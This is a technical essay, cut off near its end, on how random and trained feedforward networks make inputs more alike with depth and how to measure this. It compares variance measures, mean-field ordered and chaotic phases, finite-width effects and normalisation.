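# How feedforward networks smooth inputs and lose features across hidden layers, and how to measure it

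## What variance can mean in a neural network

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers in one direction. The input might be a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 30,000 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (Hanada, 2026, in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The output might be two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog". The layers in between are the hidden layers, and Hanada calls a network deep if it has at least two of them.

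A layer is a row of units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and puts the result through a fixed rule, the activation function. In the notation of Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, with the layer numbers dropped, unit i computes

new hᵢ = f(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where h is the list of activations from the layer below, wᵢ the weights of the unit, bᵢ its bias and f the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually in small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. An untrained network keeps the random weights it started with.

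Two activation functions matter most here. The step function outputs 0 when the sum is zero or less and 1 when it is above zero. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, also outputs 0 when the sum is zero or less, but it leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a nonlinear activation function, extra layers would add nothing. Hanada shows this by working through a two-layer network with no activation function, which reduces to a single layer.

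The nonlinearity can also erase distinctions between inputs. Hanada builds a logical AND from a step unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, both weights equal to 1, and a bias of −1.5. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.5 and the unit outputs 1. The other three combinations give −0.5 or −1.5, so the unit outputs 0 for all of them and they cannot be told apart from the output alone. A ReLU unit with the same weights and bias also outputs 0 for these three, but outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1. Other units in the layer may still distinguish those three combinations, so whether the layer has lost the distinction depends on all its units together.

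An input's hidden vector, or representation, at a layer is the list of activations that the layer produces for that input. A feature is a property of the input. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines it as the result of applying some function to the input. Under this definition, shape, colour and class label are features, and so is even something as abstract as whether four particular bits add up to an odd number. A hidden vector carries a feature if some procedure can compute the feature's value from the vector.

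As inputs pass through more hidden layers, their hidden vectors can grow more alike, which is called smoothing. Features that were plain in the input can also become unreadable. These two changes often occur together, and *Rethinking Deep Learning* (Itoh, 2024) uses the first to measure the second in untrained networks reading handwritten digits. Itoh interprets a larger variance of the output vectors as more feature information, and a smaller variance as smoother data with less of it. Checking this inference requires knowing which variance it concerns.

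### Five quantities under one name

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Neural network researchers use the term in at least five ways, which differ in what varies and which mean it is measured from.

Suppose a layer has n units, a dataset has N inputs, and hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for input x. The spread of the components inside one vector is

S(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − m(x))², with m(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(x)

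The variance across a layer's units can be computed from a single input. Layer normalisation, which Ba and colleagues introduced to speed up training, computes this variance on the weighted sums before the activation function and divides by its square root.

The variance across inputs follows one unit at a time over the whole dataset and then averages over the units:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/N) Σₓ (hᵢ(x) − μᵢ)² = tr(C)/n

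Here μᵢ is the mean activation of unit i over the N inputs. C is the n-by-n covariance matrix, which has the variances of the units on its diagonal, and its trace, tr(C), is their sum. V is the quantity relevant to smoothing, and "variance" means V unless another kind is named.

Three inputs and two units are enough to pull S and V apart.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Spread inside the vector, S |
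|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Variance of the unit over the inputs | 2/3 | 2/3 | |

For input A, the mean of 1 and 5 is 3 and both components lie 2 away from it, so S is 4. Inputs B and C also give 4. Across the three inputs, unit 1 takes the values 1, 2 and 3, with squared deviations of 1, 0 and 1, so its variance is 2/3. Unit 2 has the same variance, which makes V about 0.67. If smoothing continues until all three inputs produce the vector (2, 6), S is still 4 for every input, but V is 0. Conversely, the vectors (1, 1), (5, 5) and (9, 9) each have an S of 0, but V is about 10.7. Itoh reports an average variance of the output vectors without giving a formula, and that description fits either S or V.

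Once the inputs have class labels, V splits into two parts. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out the split for image classifiers with equally large classes. In a form that also allows unequal ones, it reads

W = (1/nN) Σₓ ‖h(x) − μ(class of x)‖²

B = (1/n) Σ p(c) ‖μ(c) − μ‖², summed over the classes c

V = W + B

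where μ(c) is the mean hidden vector of class c, p(c) the fraction of inputs that belong to it, and μ the overall mean. W is the within-class variance and B the between-class variance. If A and B in the table are cats and C is a dog, the class means are (1.5, 5.5) and (3, 7), the within-class part is 1/6 and the between-class part 1/2, and they add up to 2/3 as they should. When V falls, then, members of a class may be drawing together, or the classes may be, and a classifier gains from the one and suffers from the other. (NC1, a standard measure for trained classifiers, is a ratio of the two parts.)

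The variance of a weight over training has nothing to do with hidden vectors. de Sá, in *Variance-based Feature Importance in Neural Networks / Deep Learning*, records every weight attached to the input layer at the end of each pass through the training data. The score of input j is then

Σₖ Var[wⱼₖ] · |final wⱼₖ|

summed over the first-layer units k that the input feeds. The method rests on the assumption that the weights of an important input move more while the network trains. Itoh cites it as support for treating the variance of output vectors as a sign of feature information, which is a mismatch. The weights in Itoh's networks never change, so de Sá's variance would be zero for every one of them, whatever the output vectors did.

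Last comes the share of output variance due to one input, the basic quantity of a field known as variance-based sensitivity analysis. For an output y and an input xⱼ that is independent of the other inputs,

share of xⱼ = Var(E[y | xⱼ]) / Var(y)

The inner term is the average output when xⱼ is fixed and the other inputs vary. If y = 3x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are independent with variance 1, the output has variance 9 + 1 = 10, and x₁ accounts for 90% of it. Lampinen and colleagues apply a similar idea inside the network. They define the "variance explained" by a feature as the fraction of the hidden vectors' variance that a linear regression can predict from the feature's value alone. For a feature with two values, such as cat or dog, that fraction is B/V.

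### Two layers that mislead

Multiplying every hidden vector in a layer by 0.1 reduces V a hundredfold, from 0.67 to 0.0067 in the table, because variance grows with the square of the scale. No information is lost, because multiplying by 10 recovers the original vectors, and the next layer does this if its weights are ten times as large. If the next layer uses layer normalisation, it needs no adjustment, because Ba and colleagues show that rescaling the data doesn't change its output. A layer of ReLU units produces this tenfold reduction in its outputs when its weights and biases are divided by 10.

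Step units are an exception because they output only 0 or 1. A step unit that outputs 1 for a fraction p of the inputs has variance p(1 − p). This variance is at most 0.25 and approaches zero only when the unit gives almost every input the same output.

The other example shows the opposite error. A layer has two units, and the dataset has as many cats as dogs. The first unit tracks the photograph's brightness, which has a variance of 100 and the same distribution for cats and dogs. The second outputs 2 for every cat and 0 for every dog, which gives it a variance of 1. Setting the second unit to zero for all inputs lowers the total variance from 101 to 100, a loss of about 1%, but removes all information about the label. If the first unit were set to zero instead, the layer would lose 99% of its variance, and every label could still be read from the second unit.

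Dividing by the overall scale of the vectors corrects the first example but barely helps with the second, where the scale hardly changes. The between-class variance B drops to zero when the label is lost, as it should, but it also drops a hundredfold under harmless rescaling. The ratio B/V works in both cases, staying at 1/101 when the vectors shrink and going to zero when the second unit does. A measure of lost information therefore has to be normalised and tied to a named feature, since a layer can keep the label and lose the brightness.

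Even B/V can be low when a layer has kept the feature. In the intact layer it is only 1%, although the second unit alone is enough to get every label right. The same thing happens less starkly in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classifies its inputs by two features, an easy one and a hard one, and makes no errors on either with new data. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. A more direct check is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read the feature from the hidden vectors, because its accuracy depends on whether the classes are separable and much less on how much variance the feature explains.

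### Oversmoothing in graph networks and transformers

A large literature on "oversmoothing" concerns a different comparison. A graph neural network takes a whole graph as its input, say a set of scientific papers linked by citations, and holds one vector for each node. Every layer updates a node's vector by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, define over-smoothing as the exponential convergence of the nodes' vectors with depth, and they measure it by the square root of the Dirichlet energy,

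E = (1/v) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²

where v is the number of nodes, Xᵢ the vector of node i, and j runs over its neighbours. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the process to dollops of paint under a brush, which swirl for a while and end up as one colour. Lee argues that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, share the problem, since their attention mechanism mixes the vectors of the tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) that make up one input.

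A plain feedforward network processes each input separately. If the hidden vectors of two inputs move closer together, it is because the same weights and activation functions map both to nearby points.

In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) split the total variance of token vectors into a sum of between-class, within-class and within-sequence parts. The within-sequence part is the spread of the tokens around the mean of their own input. Oversmoothing is the collapse of this part, which a network with one vector per input does not have. The parts can move in opposite directions. When Zhang and Papyan altered some of the attention units in an image classifier to act directly on the spread of tokens within an image, the within-sequence share of the variance fell sharply and the between-class share rose. With three of the twelve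 units in each layer altered, accuracy on ImageNet photographs rose from 81.45% to 82.73%.

The rescaling problem, however, occurs in both fields. In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) doubled the weights in several graph networks on a dataset of linked papers. In one standard design, the Dirichlet energy fell sharply with depth under the original weights but rose sharply once they were doubled. When divided by the squared size of the vectors, the energy stayed almost flat in both versions. They point out that accuracy would be the same either way, because scaling up the vectors does not make the classes harder to separate.

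Feedforward and graph networks also share some of the mathematics. In *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, Epping, René, Helias and colleagues (2024) extended a theory of how deep information travels in feedforward networks to graph networks. They found that graph networks oversmooth at typical settings, but that nodes stay distinguishable even at great depth if the initial weights have a large enough variance. Variance here is the spread of the random numbers that the weights start from, which the designer chooses, rather than a measurement of activations.

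## How the similarity of two inputs changes with depth in very wide random networks

The theory that Epping and colleagues extended to graph networks goes back to *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016). It describes plain feedforward networks with random weights and very wide layers. It is a mean-field theory, which means it replaces the thousands of individual activations in a layer with a few averages. The two used here are the size of the signal that one input produces and the similarity of the signals that two inputs produce.

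### The size of one signal

Suppose a layer of n units feeds the next layer. The designer draws every weight at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, and every bias from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_b². Dividing by n stops the sums from growing with the width of the layer. Let u = w · h + b be the sum that a unit in the next layer puts through its activation function f. The weights have nothing to do with the activations arriving from below, so u is a sum of many small independent random terms. By the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian even if the weights themselves are not. Its mean is 0 and its variance is

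σ_w² · (1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ² + σ_b²

Each unit in the new layer has its own weights, so the units are many independent draws from the same distribution. With a thousand units, the average of u² over the layer is close to the variance above, and a random network behaves almost deterministically. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument layer by layer to cover networks of any depth.

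Let q be the average of u² over a layer's units for a given input. Since the activations are h = f(u), and u is Gaussian with variance q, the next layer has

new q = σ_w² · E[f(√q z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian number and E the average over it. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, q approaches a fixed value q* that depends on σ_w² and σ_b² but, as long as q* is above zero, not on the input. Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer and found that q often settled within four layers. The overall magnitude of an input, such as the contrast of a photograph, is therefore among the first things to go.

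### The similarity of two signals

Two inputs pass through the same weights, so their sums at any unit, u₁ and u₂, are correlated. The correlation equals c, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of sums. Once both signals have reached the size q*, the next layer has

new c = (σ_w² · E[f(u₁) f(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation c. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of this recursion at c = 1,

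χ₁ = σ_w² · E[f′(√q* z)²]

where f′ is the slope of the activation function. As long as the gap 1 − c is small, each layer multiplies it by about χ₁.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the correlation between any two inputs converges to c* = 1. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Nearby inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a second fixed point, with c* below 1, and the correlation between distant inputs converges to the same value. Biases make the two signals more alike because each unit adds the same bias to every input. Large weights make them less alike by pushing the sums into the bent parts of the tanh curve. Poole and colleagues found that as σ_w² grows at a fixed bias variance, c* stays at 1 at first, then drops and approaches 0.

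Features vanish in both phases because every pair of inputs ends at similarity c*, whatever its initial similarity. In the ordered phase, all photographs produce nearly the same hidden vector in deep layers. In the chaotic phase, their vectors are all equally far apart, so two cats are no closer to each other than a cat and a dog. A classifier could still memorise which vector belongs to which training photograph, but a new photograph's vector would be equally far from all of them.

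The variance across inputs behaves very differently in the two cases. The squared distance between two signals, divided by the number of units, is 2q*(1 − c), and V is half the average of this distance over all pairs of inputs. For a large dataset, measured on the sums u, that gives

V ≈ q*(1 − average c)

V therefore goes to zero in the ordered phase and to q*(1 − c*) in the chaotic phase, where it can end well above the value V started at.

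### How many layers it takes

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out the speed of this convergence. Write c = c* + ε, where ε is a small deviation from the fixed point. Expanding the recursion around c* and keeping only the first-order term gives

new ε ≈ χ* · ε, with χ* = σ_w² · E[f′(u₁) f′(u₂)]

where the average is now taken at correlation c*. After l layers the deviation has shrunk by the factor χ* to the power l, which can also be written as

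ε after l layers ≈ ε at the start · e^(−l/ξ), with ξ = −1/ln χ*

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the deviation falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and χ* = χ₁, so ξ grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1. The boundary where χ₁ = 1 is often called the edge of chaos.

A tanh network makes this concrete. If the signal size is 1, the two averages needed are E[tanh(z)²] = 0.3943 and E[tanh′(z)²] = 0.4644. With σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.2114, the recursion for q gives 2 × 0.3943 + 0.2114 = 1, so q* = 1. The slope is χ₁ = 2 × 0.4644 = 0.9288, which puts the network in the ordered phase with a depth scale of 13.5 layers. With σ_w² = 2.5 and σ_b² = 0.0143, q* is again 1, but χ₁ rises to 1.16 and the network is chaotic. Its second fixed point is c* = 0.18, where the slope is 0.92 and the depth scale about 12 layers. Iterating the recursion for a dissimilar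 pair (c = 0.2) and a similar pair (c = 0.9) gives these values:

| Layers passed | Ordered, from 0.2 | Ordered, from 0.9 | Chaotic, from 0.2 | Chaotic, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

After 80 layers, neither network distinguishes the similar pair from the dissimilar one. Yet in a dataset where most pairs start with a similarity of 0.9, V rises from 0.10 to 0.82 over those 80 layers in the chaotic network. Itoh's rule that a larger variance means more feature information would imply that the network had gained information with depth.

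Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, proved that a wide random layer stretches or shrinks the immediate surroundings of an input by the same factor in every direction. In the ordered phase, close neighbours therefore keep their arrangement as the distances between them shrink, and with unlimited precision one could recover that arrangement by magnifying the deep vectors. In practice, however, the ordered phase leaves no difference large enough to stand out against the part that all inputs share.

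At any finite depth in the chaotic phase, inputs that started close enough together have not yet separated. In the chaotic example, a pair that starts at c = 0.999999 needs roughly 80 layers to fall to 0.9. In the limit of infinite depth, the theory puts every pair of distinct inputs at the same distance. That would break a continuous line of inputs into separate points, all equally far from each other. A continuous function can't do this, and a space of N dimensions has room for at most N + 1 such points. Amari and colleagues trace the contradiction to the order of the limits, since the theory makes the layers infinitely wide first and the network infinitely deep afterwards.

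### The 2016 training experiment

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can learn only if similarities between inputs persist through its layers. They tested this by training fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The initial weight variance σ_w² ranged from 1 to 4, with σ_b² fixed at 0.05, so the networks covered a wide range of depth scales. They trained with stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp for between 200 and 14,000 steps and recorded accuracy on the training examples.

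Networks learned when their depth was at most about six times ξ, while accuracy stayed low in deeper ones. The limit looked much the same for both datasets, both algorithms and all training lengths, which suggests that it comes from the architecture and the initial weights. After six depth scales, about 1/400 of the original deviation remains. A computer can easily represent differences of that size, so rounding did not stop the training. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the number six.

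A rival explanation is that learning suffers because of gradients, the error signals that training sends backwards through the network. χ₁ also governs their size. They shrink exponentially on the way back in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Either would hamper learning even if the similarities were intact.

Schoenholz and colleagues separated the two with dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Two copies of the same input lose different activations and drift apart, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. In the ordered example above, dropping 1% of the activations lowers the similarity of two copies from 1 to about 0.992 in one layer. The sharp boundary between the phases disappears, and ξ is no longer infinite at any setting. Gradients can still keep a stable size, so very deep networks should have remained trainable if gradient size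 were all that mattered. In the experiment, dropping 1% of activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the limit well at dropout rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the loss of similarity itself does harm.

However, a long depth scale may not be enough for a network to learn. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) trained tanh networks of 300 layers with 300 units each on MNIST. With biases near zero, networks learned over a band of weight variances that began near 1. The band narrowed as the bias variance grew, and at σ_b² ≈ 0.006 the networks no longer learned within ten passes through the data, although the edge of chaos continues well past that point. The onset of learning matched much better with the weight variance at which the signal size √q is most sensitive to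 changes in σ_w², with correlations of 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The researchers' explanation is that even where similarities survive, information is lost because each input's signal size quickly settles at the common value. The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2016 experiment, in which networks learned with a bias variance about eight times as large.

### A point where the starting similarity survives

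At most points on the edge of chaos, the starting similarity is still lost, but more slowly, because the deviation falls as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows an exception at one end of the edge-of-chaos line, where the bias variance is zero and σ_w equals 1 divided by the slope of the activation function at zero. For tanh and sine activations, that means σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0.

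At this critical point q* is zero, so every signal fades away. It fades slowly, approaching 1/(2l) after l layers for tanh and 1/l for sine. The similarity c is a ratio of two quantities that shrink at the same rate, and it can settle at a value that still depends on where it started. The sine network has a simple formula for two inputs of equal size:

new q = e^(−q) · sinh(q), new c = sinh(qc) / sinh(q)

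One layer lowers q by 9%, from 0.1 to 0.0906, but lowers c only from 0.5 to 0.4994. Each layer changes c less as the signal weakens, because the activation function is almost linear close to zero and a wide random linear layer preserves angles.

Whether this works depends on the activation function's curvature at zero, f″(0). If it is zero, as for tanh and sine, the change in c at layer l is on the order of 1/l², and the sum of these changes stays finite however deep the network is. If it isn't zero, the changes are on the order of 1/l, their sum grows without limit, and c converges to a value that doesn't depend on the inputs. Large inputs also lose more than small ones. For example, starting from q = 1, a single sine layer reduces c from 0.5 to 0.44.

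Combette and colleagues checked this in sine networks with 512 units per layer, using pairs of inputs that started with similarities near −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At the critical point, the average similarities of the three groups stayed distinct. The similarities of individual pairs drifted across layers when the weights were Gaussian, an effect of finite width, but stayed steady when each layer's weight matrix was orthogonal (a rotation or reflection, apart from scale). Adding a squared sine term, which gave the activation function some curvature at zero, made all three groups converge. The groups also converged under the PyTorch library's default settings, which put the network in the ordered phase.

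With zero biases and σ_w below the critical value, q shrinks exponentially with depth, but in theory the similarities are preserved here too. In the simulation, they were preserved for a few dozen layers, until the signals became too small for the computer to represent.

At the critical point, the variance measure V shows the opposite pattern to the chaotic phase. It falls towards zero along with q, even though the similarities between inputs remain. Dividing each layer's vectors by their overall size would make those similarities visible again.

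### Random weights and infinite width

These results all assume that the weights are independent of the activations they multiply. Training breaks that independence because it adjusts the weights in response to the activations. The recursions therefore describe a network when training begins, and the 2016 experiment used them that way, to predict which networks would learn. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near a critical point, because a task introduces its own scales.

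The other assumption is infinite width, which removes random fluctuations and also affects what the network can learn. Helias and colleagues point out that when width goes to infinity while the amount of training data stays fixed, the network's internal representations do not depend on the training targets. The network would use the same representations to tell cats from dogs as to tell day from night. ReLU and step units also need separate treatment, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit and follow a different formula for angles, and the slope χ₁ has no finite value for step units.

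The theory also does not distinguish useful features from useless ones. The recursions use only sizes and similarities, so two photographs with different labels converge in exactly the same way as two that differ in brightness if their initial sizes and similarities match. A trained classifier can bring members of a class together while keeping the classes apart, but random weights cannot do this because they are drawn independently of the labels.

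## Finite width, ReLU networks and designs that keep inputs apart

Most working networks have layers of tens to thousands of units, often ReLUs, whereas the theory assumes smooth activations and infinite width. Both differences make inputs more alike as they pass through more layers.

### The angle between two inputs in a ReLU network

Let θ be the angle between two inputs' hidden vectors, so that c = cos θ. A very wide layer of ReLU units with random weights and no biases turns θ into a new angle θ′ with

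cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where θ is in radians. For two inputs at right angles, sin θ = 1 and cos θ = 0, so cos θ′ = 1/π = 0.318 and the new angle is 71.4°, or 1.247 radians. The next layer gives (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.494, which is 60.4°. Further steps give:

| Layers passed | Angle | Similarity c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 1 | 71.4° | 0.318 |
| 2 | 60.4° | 0.494 |
| 3 | 52.8° | 0.605 |
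| 4 | 47.1° | 0.681 |
| 5 | 42.6° | 0.736 |
| 20 | 18° | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5° | 0.996 |

The vectors align because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the vectors for all inputs share a positive average. The alignment slows as the angle θ between two vectors shrinks. When θ is small, each layer adds about 1/(3π) to 1/θ, so after l layers θ is close to 3π/l.

The weight variance does not appear in the rule, so it affects only the size of the signals, not the angles between them. The signal size stays constant at σ_w² = 2, the standard setting for ReLU networks (He initialisation). In the table, 20 layers reduce 1 − c from 1 to 0.05, so at σ_w² = 2, V (measured on the sums u) falls to 5% of its initial value. At σ_w² = 3, the signal size grows by half in every layer, and V grows to about 170 times its initial value. At σ_w² = 1, V falls to a twenty-millionth of its initial value.

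### The effect of finite width

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, worked out what happens when each layer has only n units. For small angles and fairly wide layers, they found

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − (2/3π)θ − ρ(n), with ρ(n) ≈ 2/n

The middle term also appears in the infinite-width rule. It is proportional to the angle, so it shrinks as the angle does, which is why the angle falls only like 1/depth at infinite width. The width term ρ(n) is the same at every layer. Subtracting a constant from a logarithm means multiplying by a constant factor, so the angle falls exponentially, at least as fast as e^(−l/n). The two terms are equal when θ = 3π/n, which the infinite-width rule reaches at a depth of about n. The width term is therefore a small correction when the network is much wider than it is deep, and it dominates when the network is deeper than it is wide.

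The extra term comes from random fluctuations in sums over a layer's units. The infinite-width rule replaces these sums with their expected values, but with n units they vary from one random network to the next. The deviations are small in a single layer but accumulate over many. They also make the angle random, adding a variance of about 8/n to ln sin²θ in each layer.

To check the formula, Jakub and Nica fed two inputs 0.1 radians (about 6°) apart into 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated distribution of ln sin²θ from the predicted one. The infinite-width rule gave too large an angle and no spread. At this depth, the spread between networks matters more than the shift in the average. The formula predicts that a typical angle shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.067 radians, compared with 0.076 at infinite width, but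 individual networks commonly differ from the typical value by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

*Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) tests whether the predicted angle is related to accuracy after training. Jakub and Nica took 45 ReLU architectures with 2 to 50 hidden layers, predicted the final angle between two orthogonal inputs in each, and trained each architecture ten times on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to be less accurate. On MNIST, where guessing gives about 10% accuracy, a network with 50 layers of 50 units averaged 24%, while the best of the 45 averaged 96%.

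Every network trained for only one pass through the data, which is 600 updates on MNIST. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a network starts to learn, and the 50-layer network might have done far better with more time. On CIFAR-10, none of the 45 architectures averaged above 37% accuracy, so even the good ones were still early in training. Depth is also a confounder, because deeper networks have smaller angles and may be harder to train for other reasons.

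### Typical networks and average networks

Smooth activation functions show a similar effect. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, follows the squared distance D between two nearby inputs through a random network of width N. Each layer multiplies D by a random factor, so ln D takes a random step at each layer and performs a random walk. Its average step, or drift, is

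drift = ln χ₁ + a₁/N

where χ₁ is the infinite-width growth factor and a₁ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the signal size. For tanh on the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.05, a₁ = −1.68.

A simplified case explains the minus sign. Suppose each layer multiplies the distance D by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average of D over many networks doesn't change. But in a typical network the two factors turn up about equally often, and each pair multiplies D by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. D therefore shrinks in most networks, and the average stays the same only because D grows in the few where 1.1 turns up unusually often.

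A typical network preserves the distance only if χ₁ is slightly above 1. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, this raises the critical weight variance by about 8/N, from 1.76 at infinite width to 1.88 at width 64. (Simulations at width 64 gave a shift of 0.14, slightly more than the formula's 0.12.) At the infinite-width value of 1.76, a typical network of width 64 shrinks D by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers. The average of D over all networks grows slightly at the same setting, so its critical point shifts in the opposite direction. Caesar uses this difference to explain why earlier calculations of averages showed no shift at order 1/N, while simulations of single networks showed a shift towards larger weights. The typical value is the relevant one for training, which involves a single network.

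Gradients follow the same random walk going back through the layers. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output when the weight variance is 1.76, and 83% when it is 1.88. The width correction therefore applies to both distances and gradients. Separating their effects on training still requires a test like the dropout experiment by Schoenholz and colleagues.

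Caesar also estimated how much information about the inputs' original similarity survives. Each test sent 128 pairs of inputs with known similarities through one network and measured how well a pair's final similarity predicted its initial similarity. After 40 layers of width 64, tanh networks with a small signal size retained about 0.8 bits per pair and ReLU networks about 0.36. These figures are a proxy for mutual information, because the method treats all scatter as Gaussian noise. Larger signals pushed the tanh units further into the curved part of the function, and less information survived above a certain signal size, which was smaller for deeper networks.

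These results led to an initialisation rule, Crinit. It chooses the largest signal size that avoids this loss, and then the weight variance that preserves typical distances at the network's actual width. Caesar tested it on MNIST with a hundred networks of width 64 per setting, trained for two passes through the data without normalisation or residual connections. Mean test accuracies were:

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
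|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% (79 networks; 21 diverged) |

The infinite-width edge of chaos in the second row uses the same rule for signal size as Crinit, and its accuracy matches Crinit's within error at both depths. Most of the gain therefore comes from the signal size and from a first layer that produces that size immediately. In a thousand paired runs at 32 layers, the width correction reduced the steps needed to reach 85% training accuracy from 166 to 159 and did not change the final accuracy.

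### Normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit by the size of its activations over a batch of inputs. Suppose one unit outputs 10 for input A and 9 for input B, and another outputs 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. The hidden vectors for A and B are then (10, 0.2) and (9, −0.1), which have a similarity of 0.9995. Dividing each unit's two outputs by the square root of the sum of their squares gives (0.74, 0.89) and (0.67, −0.45), which have a similarity of 0.10. The second unit responds weakly to what the inputs have in common, and rescaling amplifies its outputs and the difference between them.

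Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, analysed this rescaling in random networks with linear activations. They proved that, after l + 1 layers, the hidden vectors' expected departure from being mutually orthogonal is at most

2(1 − 2α/3)^l + 3m/(α√n)

where n is the width, m the number of inputs in the batch and α a positive constant that bounds how close the vectors come to being linearly dependent. In their simulations the departure fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then levelled off. Without batch normalisation, as *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) describes, the hidden vectors of such a network all end up along one line.

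Mutually orthogonal vectors are easy to tell apart, but as in the chaotic phase, they no longer reflect which inputs were similar. V does not measure this loss. The usual form of batch normalisation also subtracts each unit's mean over the batch, so every unit's variance is 1 at every layer (before any learned rescaling), whether or not the original similarities are preserved.

Layer normalisation works on one input at a time. Dividing a vector by its size leaves its direction unchanged, but subtracting the mean over the units can change the angle between two vectors. After a ReLU layer, it removes the positive average that all the vectors share, and the rule for similarity becomes

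new c = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ − 1) / (π − 1)

Orthogonal inputs then stay orthogonal, and a similarity of 0.9 falls to 0.87 instead of rising to 0.91. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023) proved in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* that the hidden vectors in random networks of this design approach mutual orthogonality exponentially fast with depth.

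If the normalisation comes before the activation function, it has almost nothing to subtract, because the sums in a wide random layer already average close to zero, so the ordinary ReLU rule still applies. This may explain why normalisation brought little or no benefit in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, where Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) trained 101-layer image classifiers without residual connections on ImageNet, using stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy was 41.6% without normalisation, 43.4% with batch normalisation and 28.6% with layer normalisation. They point to exploding gradients in the batch-normalised networks and to similarities that still collapse in the layer-normalised ones.

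### Residual connections

A residual connection, also called a shortcut or skip connection, adds a block's input to its output, so that the next vector is h + f(h). In a version that keeps the signal size constant, the next vector is wh + √(1 − w²) f(h), and the similarity of two inputs becomes

new c = w²c + (1 − w²) × (similarity after f)

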